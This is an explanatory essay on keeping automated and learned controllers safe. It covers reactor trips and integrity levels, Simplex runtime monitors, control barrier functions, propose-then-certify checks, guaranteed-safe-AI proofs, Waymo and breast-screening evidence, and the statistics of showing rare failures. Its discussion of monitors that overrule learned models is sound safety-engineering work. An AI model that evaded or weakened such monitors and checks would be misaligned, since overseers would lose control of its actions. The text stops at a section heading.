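Closing the feed to an overheating chemical reactor before the vessel bursts takes no moral judgment, and people are not especially good at it. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to act correctly one time in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may be able to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred. An automatic trip can be more reliable than that, and engineers can calculate by how much.

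### A rule small enough to check

Suppose the reactor's trip has three pressure sensors and closes the feed when at least two of them read 10 bar or more. Each reading is either below 10 bar or not, so there are eight combinations. Four should close the feed and four should leave it open, and a technician can test all eight in a morning. The trip does not learn, so the results will still hold next year unless a part breaks or somebody changes the program. It also has no production target that could be traded off against the pressure limit.

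In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, the engineer Marvin Rausand lists four properties that a layer of protection should have. It should guard against one particular hazardous event. It should be independent, so that no single cause can disable both it and another layer. Its design should allow for parts that break and for the designers' own mistakes. People should be able to check regularly that it works.

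A large control program may have none of these properties, even if people wrote every line of it. HSE tells designers to favour simple technology over complex technology. The case for logical control is therefore much stronger for a small rule that stops the feed at 10 bar than for ten thousand rules that run the whole plant.

### From sensor to valve

A safety instrumented system such as the trip has three parts, which act in order:

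1. The sensors turn the pressure in the vessel into electrical signals.
2. A logic solver, often a small dedicated computer, counts how many signals have reached 10 bar. If at least two have, it cuts the power that holds the valve open.
3. The valve closes. Designers often fit a spring to shut it, so that a power cut also stops the feed.

The valve should then stay shut until somebody resets it, since HSE wants a good justification for any trip that resets itself.

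The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from an industry group, works through a very similar trip. It has three sensors, a logic solver with duplicate parts, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The trip fails about 0.13% of the times the plant needs it. The valves account for about 81% of those failures and the sensors for 18%. The logic solver accounts for only 0.15%, so a more sophisticated one would barely reduce the failure rate.

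Valves perform poorly partly because they rarely move. One can seize without anybody noticing until the plant needs it, so technicians run proof tests to find hidden faults. With a test once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the test misses some faults. The workshop's failure figure for the trip rises from 0.13% to 0.34% when it accounts for tests that find only 85% of valve faults, along with some other imperfections.

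These percentages cover only parts that break at random. Rausand calls the other kind systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, software or procedures and persist until somebody corrects the mistake. If an engineer set the trip to 100 bar instead of 10, its hardware figures would still be excellent, but it would never close the feed in time. A logical system can also act exactly as programmed on a false reading, as flight software did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Because these systems behave repeatably, they also repeat their errors, though testing is more likely to find an error that happens every time.

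### Four integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a trip that the plant needs no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
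| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The workshop's trip is in level 2. HSE's typical operator falls just short of level 1, and its best operator reaches the top of that level. A system needs more than a good calculation to qualify for a level, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design the hardware and write the software.

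### What a shared sensor costs

Suppose the reactor's learned model drives the pressure too high once every two years on average, and the trip fails on 0.5% of those occasions. The plant can expect 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 accidents a year, or one every 400 years. A company with 400 such reactors should therefore expect about one accident a year. With a typical operator in place of the trip, the same reactor would have an accident every 20 years on average.

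Now suppose the owner saves money by connecting the trip to the sensor that the model already uses. If that sensor sticks at 6 bar, the model keeps feeding the reactor and the trip does not activate, so the same fault causes the emergency and disables the protection. If this happens on 2% of demands, the expected accident rate is 0.5 × (0.005 + 0.02) = 0.0125 a year, or one every 80 years. The trip's rule and valve are unchanged, but the protection has dropped from level 2 to level 1.

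Better parts for the rest of the trip would hardly help, because the shared sensor alone would cause an accident every 100 years even if the trip's logic and valve never failed. A second sensor with its own wiring would help far more. This is why The 61508 Association (2017) lists reducing common failures as one reason to keep a safety system separate from the ordinary control system.

A duplicate part adds less protection when a single cause can disable both parts. One valve of the kind in the 2024 workshop would fail on roughly 1% of demands. If two such valves failed for unrelated reasons, both would fail together on only about 0.01%. Under the workshop's assumption that one failure in ten has a cause that affects both valves, such as the same maintenance mistake, the figure rises to about 0.1%.

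The 400-year figure also depends on the learned model. If an update doubled the model's errors to one a year, the interval between accidents would fall to 200 years, even with the trip unchanged. For an ordinary control system, HSE lets a company claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. A company that wants to claim a lower rate for its model has to treat the model as part of the safety system.

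Separate equipment can also fail when the same people neglect all of it. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge with alarms and an independent switch that should have shut off the incoming fuel. The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning, so its alarms never sounded. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers thought the padlock was meant to stop tampering and left it off. Petrol spilled for nearly half an hour before the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

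The gauge had been sticking on and off since August, and neither the managers nor the maintenance contractors had dealt with it properly. A calculation that treated the gauge and the switch as independent would not have accounted for this neglect. Logical control removes the need for an operator to react in time, but it still requires people who understand the equipment, including the purpose of the padlock.

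### Acting while recovery is still possible

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a reactor can shut off its feed, so its safety system has to be able to fly it. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor can overrule the main controller. The controller in this case was a person, but a monitor can overrule a learned model in the same way.

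The simplest form is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that does the job well, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after one short interval if it carried out the complex controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

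The safe set has to leave out many states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but which no controller could stop in time. The monitor must therefore keep checking whether the backup could still recover, and hand over control while it can.

The reactor's limit needs the same kind of margin, because the reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed closes. If the vessel bursts at 15 bar and the pressure can climb another 3 bar after the valve shuts, a trip at 10 bar leaves 2 bar to spare. With a trip at 13 bar, the pressure could reach 16 bar and burst the vessel even if the valve closed correctly.

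Simplex also partly solves the problem that AI developers replace their models every few months. The safety proof concerns the monitor and the backup, and it holds whatever the complex controller does, so engineers can install a new model without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the complex controller, and the reactor calculation shows why, since every extra error is another chance for the protection to fail.

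The safety of a logical control system depends largely on whether its backup action is safe. A car can brake to a halt, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit. Pulling over to the kerb can be dangerous, even though it seems a sensible backup. The Cruise car did this with a pedestrian underneath it.

Engineers also have to work out which states the backup can recover from, which is difficult for a complicated machine. If their estimate is too cautious, the backup keeps interrupting a controller that is working correctly, and if it is too generous, the backup takes over too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a 2026 paper on Simplex, treats this problem as the main constraint on a good switching rule.

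### A braking rule with numbers

A Simplex monitor leaves the complex controller alone until the last safe moment, then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction that starts earlier. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that a command must meet:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and u is the command. The function h(x) measures the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The dot means rate of change, so ḣ(x, u) is how fast the margin grows or shrinks when the machine in state x carries out command u. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin rises. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not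 at all once it reaches zero. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state the engineers are considering must have at least one available command that satisfies the condition.

Take a car driving straight towards a wall at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second (5 m/s²). Its stopping distance is 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. Let h be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, and let α(h) be 0.5h, so that the margin may shrink by no more than half its current size per second. The condition then sets a limit on the car's acceleration:

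| Distance to the wall | Margin h | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerating by up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Holding speed, or braking |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

A filter applies the rule by choosing the permitted command closest to the controller's. If a learned model commands braking of 1 m/s² at 60 metres from the wall, the filter increases this to 2.5 m/s². If the model commands 4 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

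The rule is reliable only if its figure for the brakes is accurate. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs about 67 metres to stop. At 60 metres the formula still shows a margin of 20 metres, although a collision is already certain. Engineers can avoid this by assuming the weakest braking the car might ever have, but the car will then brake earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry.

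### Constraints around a generative model

A braking filter suits a controller that outputs a single number. Generative models output plans, schedules and instructions, and *Assured autonomy* argues for formal constraints on these too. The paper describes an "autonomy paradox", in which a system with more freedom to act needs more structure around it. Instructions in a prompt don't provide that structure because nothing enforces them, and penalties during training only make violations less likely.

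The paper's alternative is "propose-then-certify". A learned component proposes a plan, and a separate mathematical program checks it against hard limits, such as the rule that a warehouse can't ship more than it holds. If the plan breaks a limit, the program can replace it with the nearest plan that doesn't, or fall back on a conservative policy. It also logs these repairs, and frequent repairs count as a warning that can lead to tighter limits or a human review. At the reactor, engineers would want to know why a model's commands needed correcting forty times a week, even if it had never caused an accident.

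According to the paper, a second AI model is a poor certifier because it often has the same training data and blind spots as the first. Both models can then miss the same error, just as two safety systems that share a sensor can both fail when the sensor does.

The paper also favours changing the generator to a type that uses randomness only at the start and fixed equations after that, so that engineers can replay any output exactly. It concedes that this doesn't make the output safe, and that a deterministic system with the wrong limits may spread the mistake faster.

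The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment testing whether it prevents accidents. Its best evidence comes from electricity grids, whose operators already plan for the loss of one major component and then, after adjusting, for the loss of another. Those rules are good evidence that hard limits can govern a large, complicated system. They are weaker evidence for generative models, because the effects of a model's failure are harder to predict than those of a failed power line.

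### Guaranteed safe AI

Filters and certifiers check commands as they arrive. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to provide a mathematical guarantee for the whole system, with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the reactor, this would be a set of equations linking feed, cooling, temperature and pressure.
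- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that the pressure never reaches 15 bar.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof may cover only the AI's outputs, so people need not understand how the AI works inside. The authors rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the ranking runs from having none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to equations that experts have fully audited or derived from physics. Checking even simple software with proofs has taken specialists a great deal of work. The authors hoped AI would take over much of it, and AI has since begun to write such proofs.

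They argue that testing alone can't give the same confidence. A driverless car that covers a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once per million miles, but only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers might take advantage of the car once they get used to it. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before engineers had a deeper theory of structures. The comparison supports the use of theory in general, though a bridge can behave in far fewer ways than a general AI agent.

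Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. With a world model, those assumptions are at least written down where people can check them. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

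This reply is fair, but the formula shows that the guarantee weakens as steps accumulate. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the guarantee is still 99% after 10,000 steps. A reactor controller that acts every five seconds reaches that number in about 14 hours. After a year and more than six million steps, the guaranteed probability is about 0.2%. The real reactor would probably do much better, since this figure is only a lower bound, but a guarantee that low is of little use. A proof over long periods needs either a remarkably accurate model or regular checks that its assumptions still hold. The paper's design for a driverless car includes such checks, along with a backup system that has fewer rules to follow.

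Dalrymple also launched a programme on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out the original plan from early 2024, which was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA described a change from controlling physical systems to building a broader toolkit for checking software, hardware and other things (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the rapid advance of AI as the reason for the change and cybersecurity as the main use. The change moves the programme's effort away from plants like the reactor, but it doesn't refute the 2024 proposal.

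### What a rule can refer to

These methods work only for dangers that a machine can measure and an engineer can define, such as pressure above 10 bar. They cannot detect that a child is about to run into the road, because no instrument measures this and nobody can write a complete rule for recognizing it in a camera image.

In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry that was crossing the road. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites the American investigators' finding that the system was not designed to identify the crossing lorry and could not do so. Dobbe applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that a controller must be able to find out the state of whatever it controls. Even the best braking rule would not have helped the car, because its sensors had not detected anything to brake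 for.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way round this by keeping the rule logical and using a learned model to recognise the concepts in it. For example, an engineer writes "if a person is in the car's path, brake", and a neural network detects whether the camera shows a person. The rule is easy to inspect, but the network isn't. If the network misses one child in a thousand, the car will fail to brake for that child even if the rule is flawless. Anyone who wants learned models kept out of safety-critical decisions altogether could not accept this, because the network's answer determines whether the car brakes.

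A second, different sensor can reduce the risk. If a camera and a radar each miss one child in a thousand for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a million. If just 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both will miss about one in 90,000. Engineers have to establish how often the two sensors fail for the same reason, as they do with a pair of valves.

A cautious rule can sometimes make a difficult concept unnecessary. If a car always drives slowly enough to stop for a child running out from behind a parked van, it doesn't need to predict whether one will. With brakes of 5 m/s², it needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 3 metres from 20 km/h. However, it would have to crawl down every street with parked cars, which most human drivers don't do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest applying this approach to human behaviour in general, by listing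 everything people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case.

Some decisions have no such substitute. "Do not fire on civilians" is a short rule, but whether somebody is a civilian can depend on what they are doing and why, which a radar or pressure gauge cannot measure. A person or a learned model would have to make that judgement before a weapon could follow the rule.

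## The case for letting AI decide where it does better

Nobody can write a rule that recognizes a child about to run into the road, so either a person or a learned model has to do it. People who would let AI decide think that control should go to whatever causes the least harm, and that a death should count the same whether a person or a machine caused it. On this view, keeping a safer system out of a dangerous job also harms the people it would have spared, even though nobody can name them.

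Under this principle, each task should go to whichever option has the lowest expected harm (the chance of each kind of accident multiplied by the damage it does), whether that is a person, a logical control system, a learned model or some combination of them. For stopping the reactor's feed at 10 bar, the best option would probably be a simple trip. The chosen option needn't be perfect. The robotaxi company Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

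Waymo stands to gain from that conclusion, but its record is the best available test of the principle because it has driven far more miles without a driver than its American rivals and publishes its mileage.

### Waymo's injury record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. The counts come from reports that federal rules require.

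Waymo's researchers base the human benchmark on police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of them.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes avoided |
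|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 (82%) |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 (95%) |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers, so they avoided about 3.1 per million miles, or one every 320,000 miles. They had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the benchmark rate. The number of people hurt is unknown, because the federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash. In an earlier update, when its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented a serious-injury crash about every eight days. Banning them for a year at that scale would have led to about 45 more such crashes, assuming human drivers took over the miles.

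Chance can't explain a gap this large. If crashes occur independently, as Waymo's method assumes, 182 crashes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The improvement is greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against a predicted 404. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had already found a 96% reduction there over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Cummings linked these crashes to cars braking for obstacles that aren't there.

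The human benchmark is easier to dispute than the count of Waymo's crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark drops to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction shrinks to 74%. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the avoided crashes, because Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Leaving San Francisco out lowers the reduction, but it is still 73%.

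The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate.

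IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, but this method can't show how often crashes happen. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's.

### What the comparison leaves out

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several independent researchers. Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. About half their mileage in California is without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car who could be injured. Remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, and Cummings argues that no safety claim is complete without details of this "human babysitting".

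The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the human benchmark also comes from city streets. Airbags fire even in an empty car, and airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. The two articles also disagree about deaths, but Waymo had only two fatal crashes in its first 127 million miles, neither clearly its fault, which is too few to support either side.

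These replies support the result only for the conditions Waymo has chosen. The five cities in the comparison get little or no snow, for example, so the record can't justify driving in a Minnesota winter. It also can't justify using another company's cars. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox, because neither published its driverless mileage. Under the least-harm principle, a city could admit Waymo and turn away a rival that uses the same kind of technology.

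The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers or taxi drivers too, but lacks the mileage data. The principle requires a comparison with whoever would otherwise have driven. For a passenger leaving a bar, that might be a drunk driver or a professional one, and the robotaxi's benefit differs greatly between the two.

Cheap, pleasant robotaxis may also lead people to travel more. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, although the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes per mile are falling. Because Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, people who switched from driving could travel five times as far and still have fewer injury crashes in total. But passengers who would otherwise have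 taken a train face more risk, because trains are safer than robotaxis.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not show how well the cars drive on freeways.

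On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

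Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. In June it recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove onto closed freeways, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California pointed out that the November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections.

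Two more recalls followed on November 19, each covering 4,488 cars, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered in 11 incidents since the start of October. Waymo did not yet have a software fix for this. The other concerns how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, then rolled forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo had already corrected that fault.

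Waymo's injury rate excludes near misses, so it doesn't include the closed-lane incidents, in which nobody was hurt. An injury rate can also hide a dangerous weakness in rare situations. Suppose human drivers cause 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, almost all through speeding, drink or inattention. A machine that reduces those to 0.5 but adds 0.17 by misreading roadworks has a total of 0.67, the same as Waymo's. It causes 82% fewer injury crashes overall, but road workers may be in more danger than they were with human drivers.

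Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how strange such errors can be. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. According to the company's explanation in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a report on its December 2025 recall, the software was designed to keep out of the way of buses, so a car that had stopped for one could drive on to avoid blocking it while the lights were still flashing. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but rarely because they are trying to get out of the way.

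Most of Waymo's school bus safety violations happened after the company said it had fixed the fault, and federal regulators are investigating 2,895 of its cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's account, reported by Motor1, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are still examining the case. If Waymo is right, AI reduced the harm there, whereas an attentive human driver would probably never have entered the closed lanes. The collision may therefore be weaker evidence about the software than the closed-lanes case, even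 though it looks worse.

California barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. This fits the least-harm principle, since an automated driver can be better than people in one setting and worse in another. But nobody has published a comparison of injury rates on freeways, so nobody knows whether the ban prevents injuries or causes them by sending passengers back to human drivers. The state still had good reason to act, because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people might be working on foot, and reliable injury figures would have been available only after people had been hurt.

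### Breast screening in Sweden

Medical researchers can avoid most disputes over benchmarks by assigning patients at random. The MASAI trial did this with nearly 106,000 women who attended breast screening in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the AI group, the work was divided as follows:

- An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read the rest.
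- The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. Radiologists were told to study the images first and turn the marks on at the end.
- Radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests. Their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1% unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

The AI decided by itself only whether a second radiologist would read an examination, and for about nine women in ten it assigned no second reader. This could matter, because a woman with cancer who gets a low score loses one chance of having it found. But a radiologist read every examination, and when the software failed on 342 of them, those women got the standard procedure.

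*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening with AI found one more cancer for roughly every 700 women, with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms.

Finding more cancers is less useful if the extra ones would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening has missed them and before the next. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval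 of 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do, but the confidence interval is too wide to show that AI reduced these cancers.

In a breast cancer trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

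MASAI is therefore good evidence for letting AI decide where to spend radiologists' time, but it did not test replacing them with AI. Sánchez also describes a system that does work alone, screening people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist checked the images before it gave a result. It met targets that the American regulator had set in advance, which showed that it was good enough to approve but not that it does better than an eye doctor.

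### Formulas against experts

The idea that a machine can judge better than an expert is older than learned models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

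*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement on health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The formulas were still more accurate when the experts had more experience.

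Many of these formulas were very simple. Lewis Goldberg tested one in 1965 on a common task for clinical psychologists, telling psychosis from neurosis using a patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. His rule added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the result with a fixed number. It was right about 70% of the time. The 29 psychologists and trainees he compared it with averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

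Anyone can check Goldberg's rule with a pencil, so it is a logical system for the purposes of the proposal to exclude AI. This research counts against leaving measurable, repetitive judgements to people, but it supports written rules at least as much as it supports neural networks, so someone who wants logical systems to control dangerous decisions can accept all of it.

But somebody had to supply the right numbers for the formulas. In driving and reading X-rays, the input is an image, so the case for learned models is stronger there.

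Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula might accurately predict which evenings a professor will go to the cinema, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg can safely ignore the prediction. The closed lanes in California were a similar exception, which human drivers would have noticed.

### Shared faults and unwilling bystanders

Cars that run the same software can all have the same fault, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are unrelated, about four cars stop each day, and tow trucks can deal with them. If the stalls all have the same cause, all 4,000 cars stop at once about once every three years, even though the average number of stalls per day is the same. Something like this happened on a smaller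 scale in December 2025, when a power cut put San Francisco's traffic lights out and many Waymo cars froze, blocking major intersections.

Supporters of the least-harm principle can reply that harm should be counted across the whole fleet, including the harm done when a car blocks an ambulance. Shared software also lets one repair reach every car, whereas what one driver learns rarely improves anyone else's driving. The school-bus recall weakens this reply, because violations continued after the repair reached the fleet.

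Updates can also introduce new faults. Zipper quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who thinks companies should restart their safety count after every major update. Restarting would discard useful evidence, but continuing the old count assumes that the new software is at least as good. Waymo says it tests every major update before release.

The remaining objection is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, haven't consented to the use of robotaxis on their streets. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents a comparison with medicine, where a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. Local politicians have a related complaint. In California, state agencies regulate robotaxis, so a city that objects has little power to keep them out.

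But pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while the human-driver benchmark predicts 93, so most people on foot have reason to prefer them. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, thinks driverless cars should meet a higher standard than people. If that standard keeps out cars that are already safer than human drivers, human drivers will hurt some people while the makers improve the cars.

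A narrower condition would require that no group of bystanders be in more danger than with human drivers. A low average risk across the city would not meet it if the cars made everyone else safer but put road workers in more danger. California's freeway ban gives those workers some protection until Waymo can show that its cars recognize a closed lane.

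## Whether an AI system can be shown to be safe enough

Engineers use the word "assurance" for the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system can be safe for years before anyone has this evidence. Months without an accident are not enough to show that a system is safe, because a dangerous system can also run that long without one.

The stated use matters because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. An engineer can test the claim that, with working sensors and the usual catalyst, the reactor's learned model pushes the pressure to 10 bar no more than once every two years, but not the claim that the model is simply safe.

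### The rule of three

Suppose an inspector watches the reactor for 300 days and the pressure never reaches 10 bar. If the model has a chance p of failing on any given day, and the days are independent, its chance of getting through n days without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The inspector wants to know how high p could be without making the clean record very surprising. By convention, "very surprising" means a chance of 5%:

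(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 days without a failure, the inspector can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than 1% of days. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 days is too few to show that. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 days has a 74% chance of passing the same test, so the test barely distinguishes it from one that never fails.

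The trials also have to be independent. The model resets the feed every five seconds, or about 17,000 times a day, but each reading is nearly the same as the one before it. Its owner would therefore be wrong to count each setting as a trial and claim a failure rate below one in a million after six months. A calm month on one supplier's reactant may test the model on little more than a single situation.

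For very rare failures, the rule requires more testing than anyone can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such an error, which is about 340,000 years for one continuously running system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

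In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating this would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet.

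### What Waymo's miles establish

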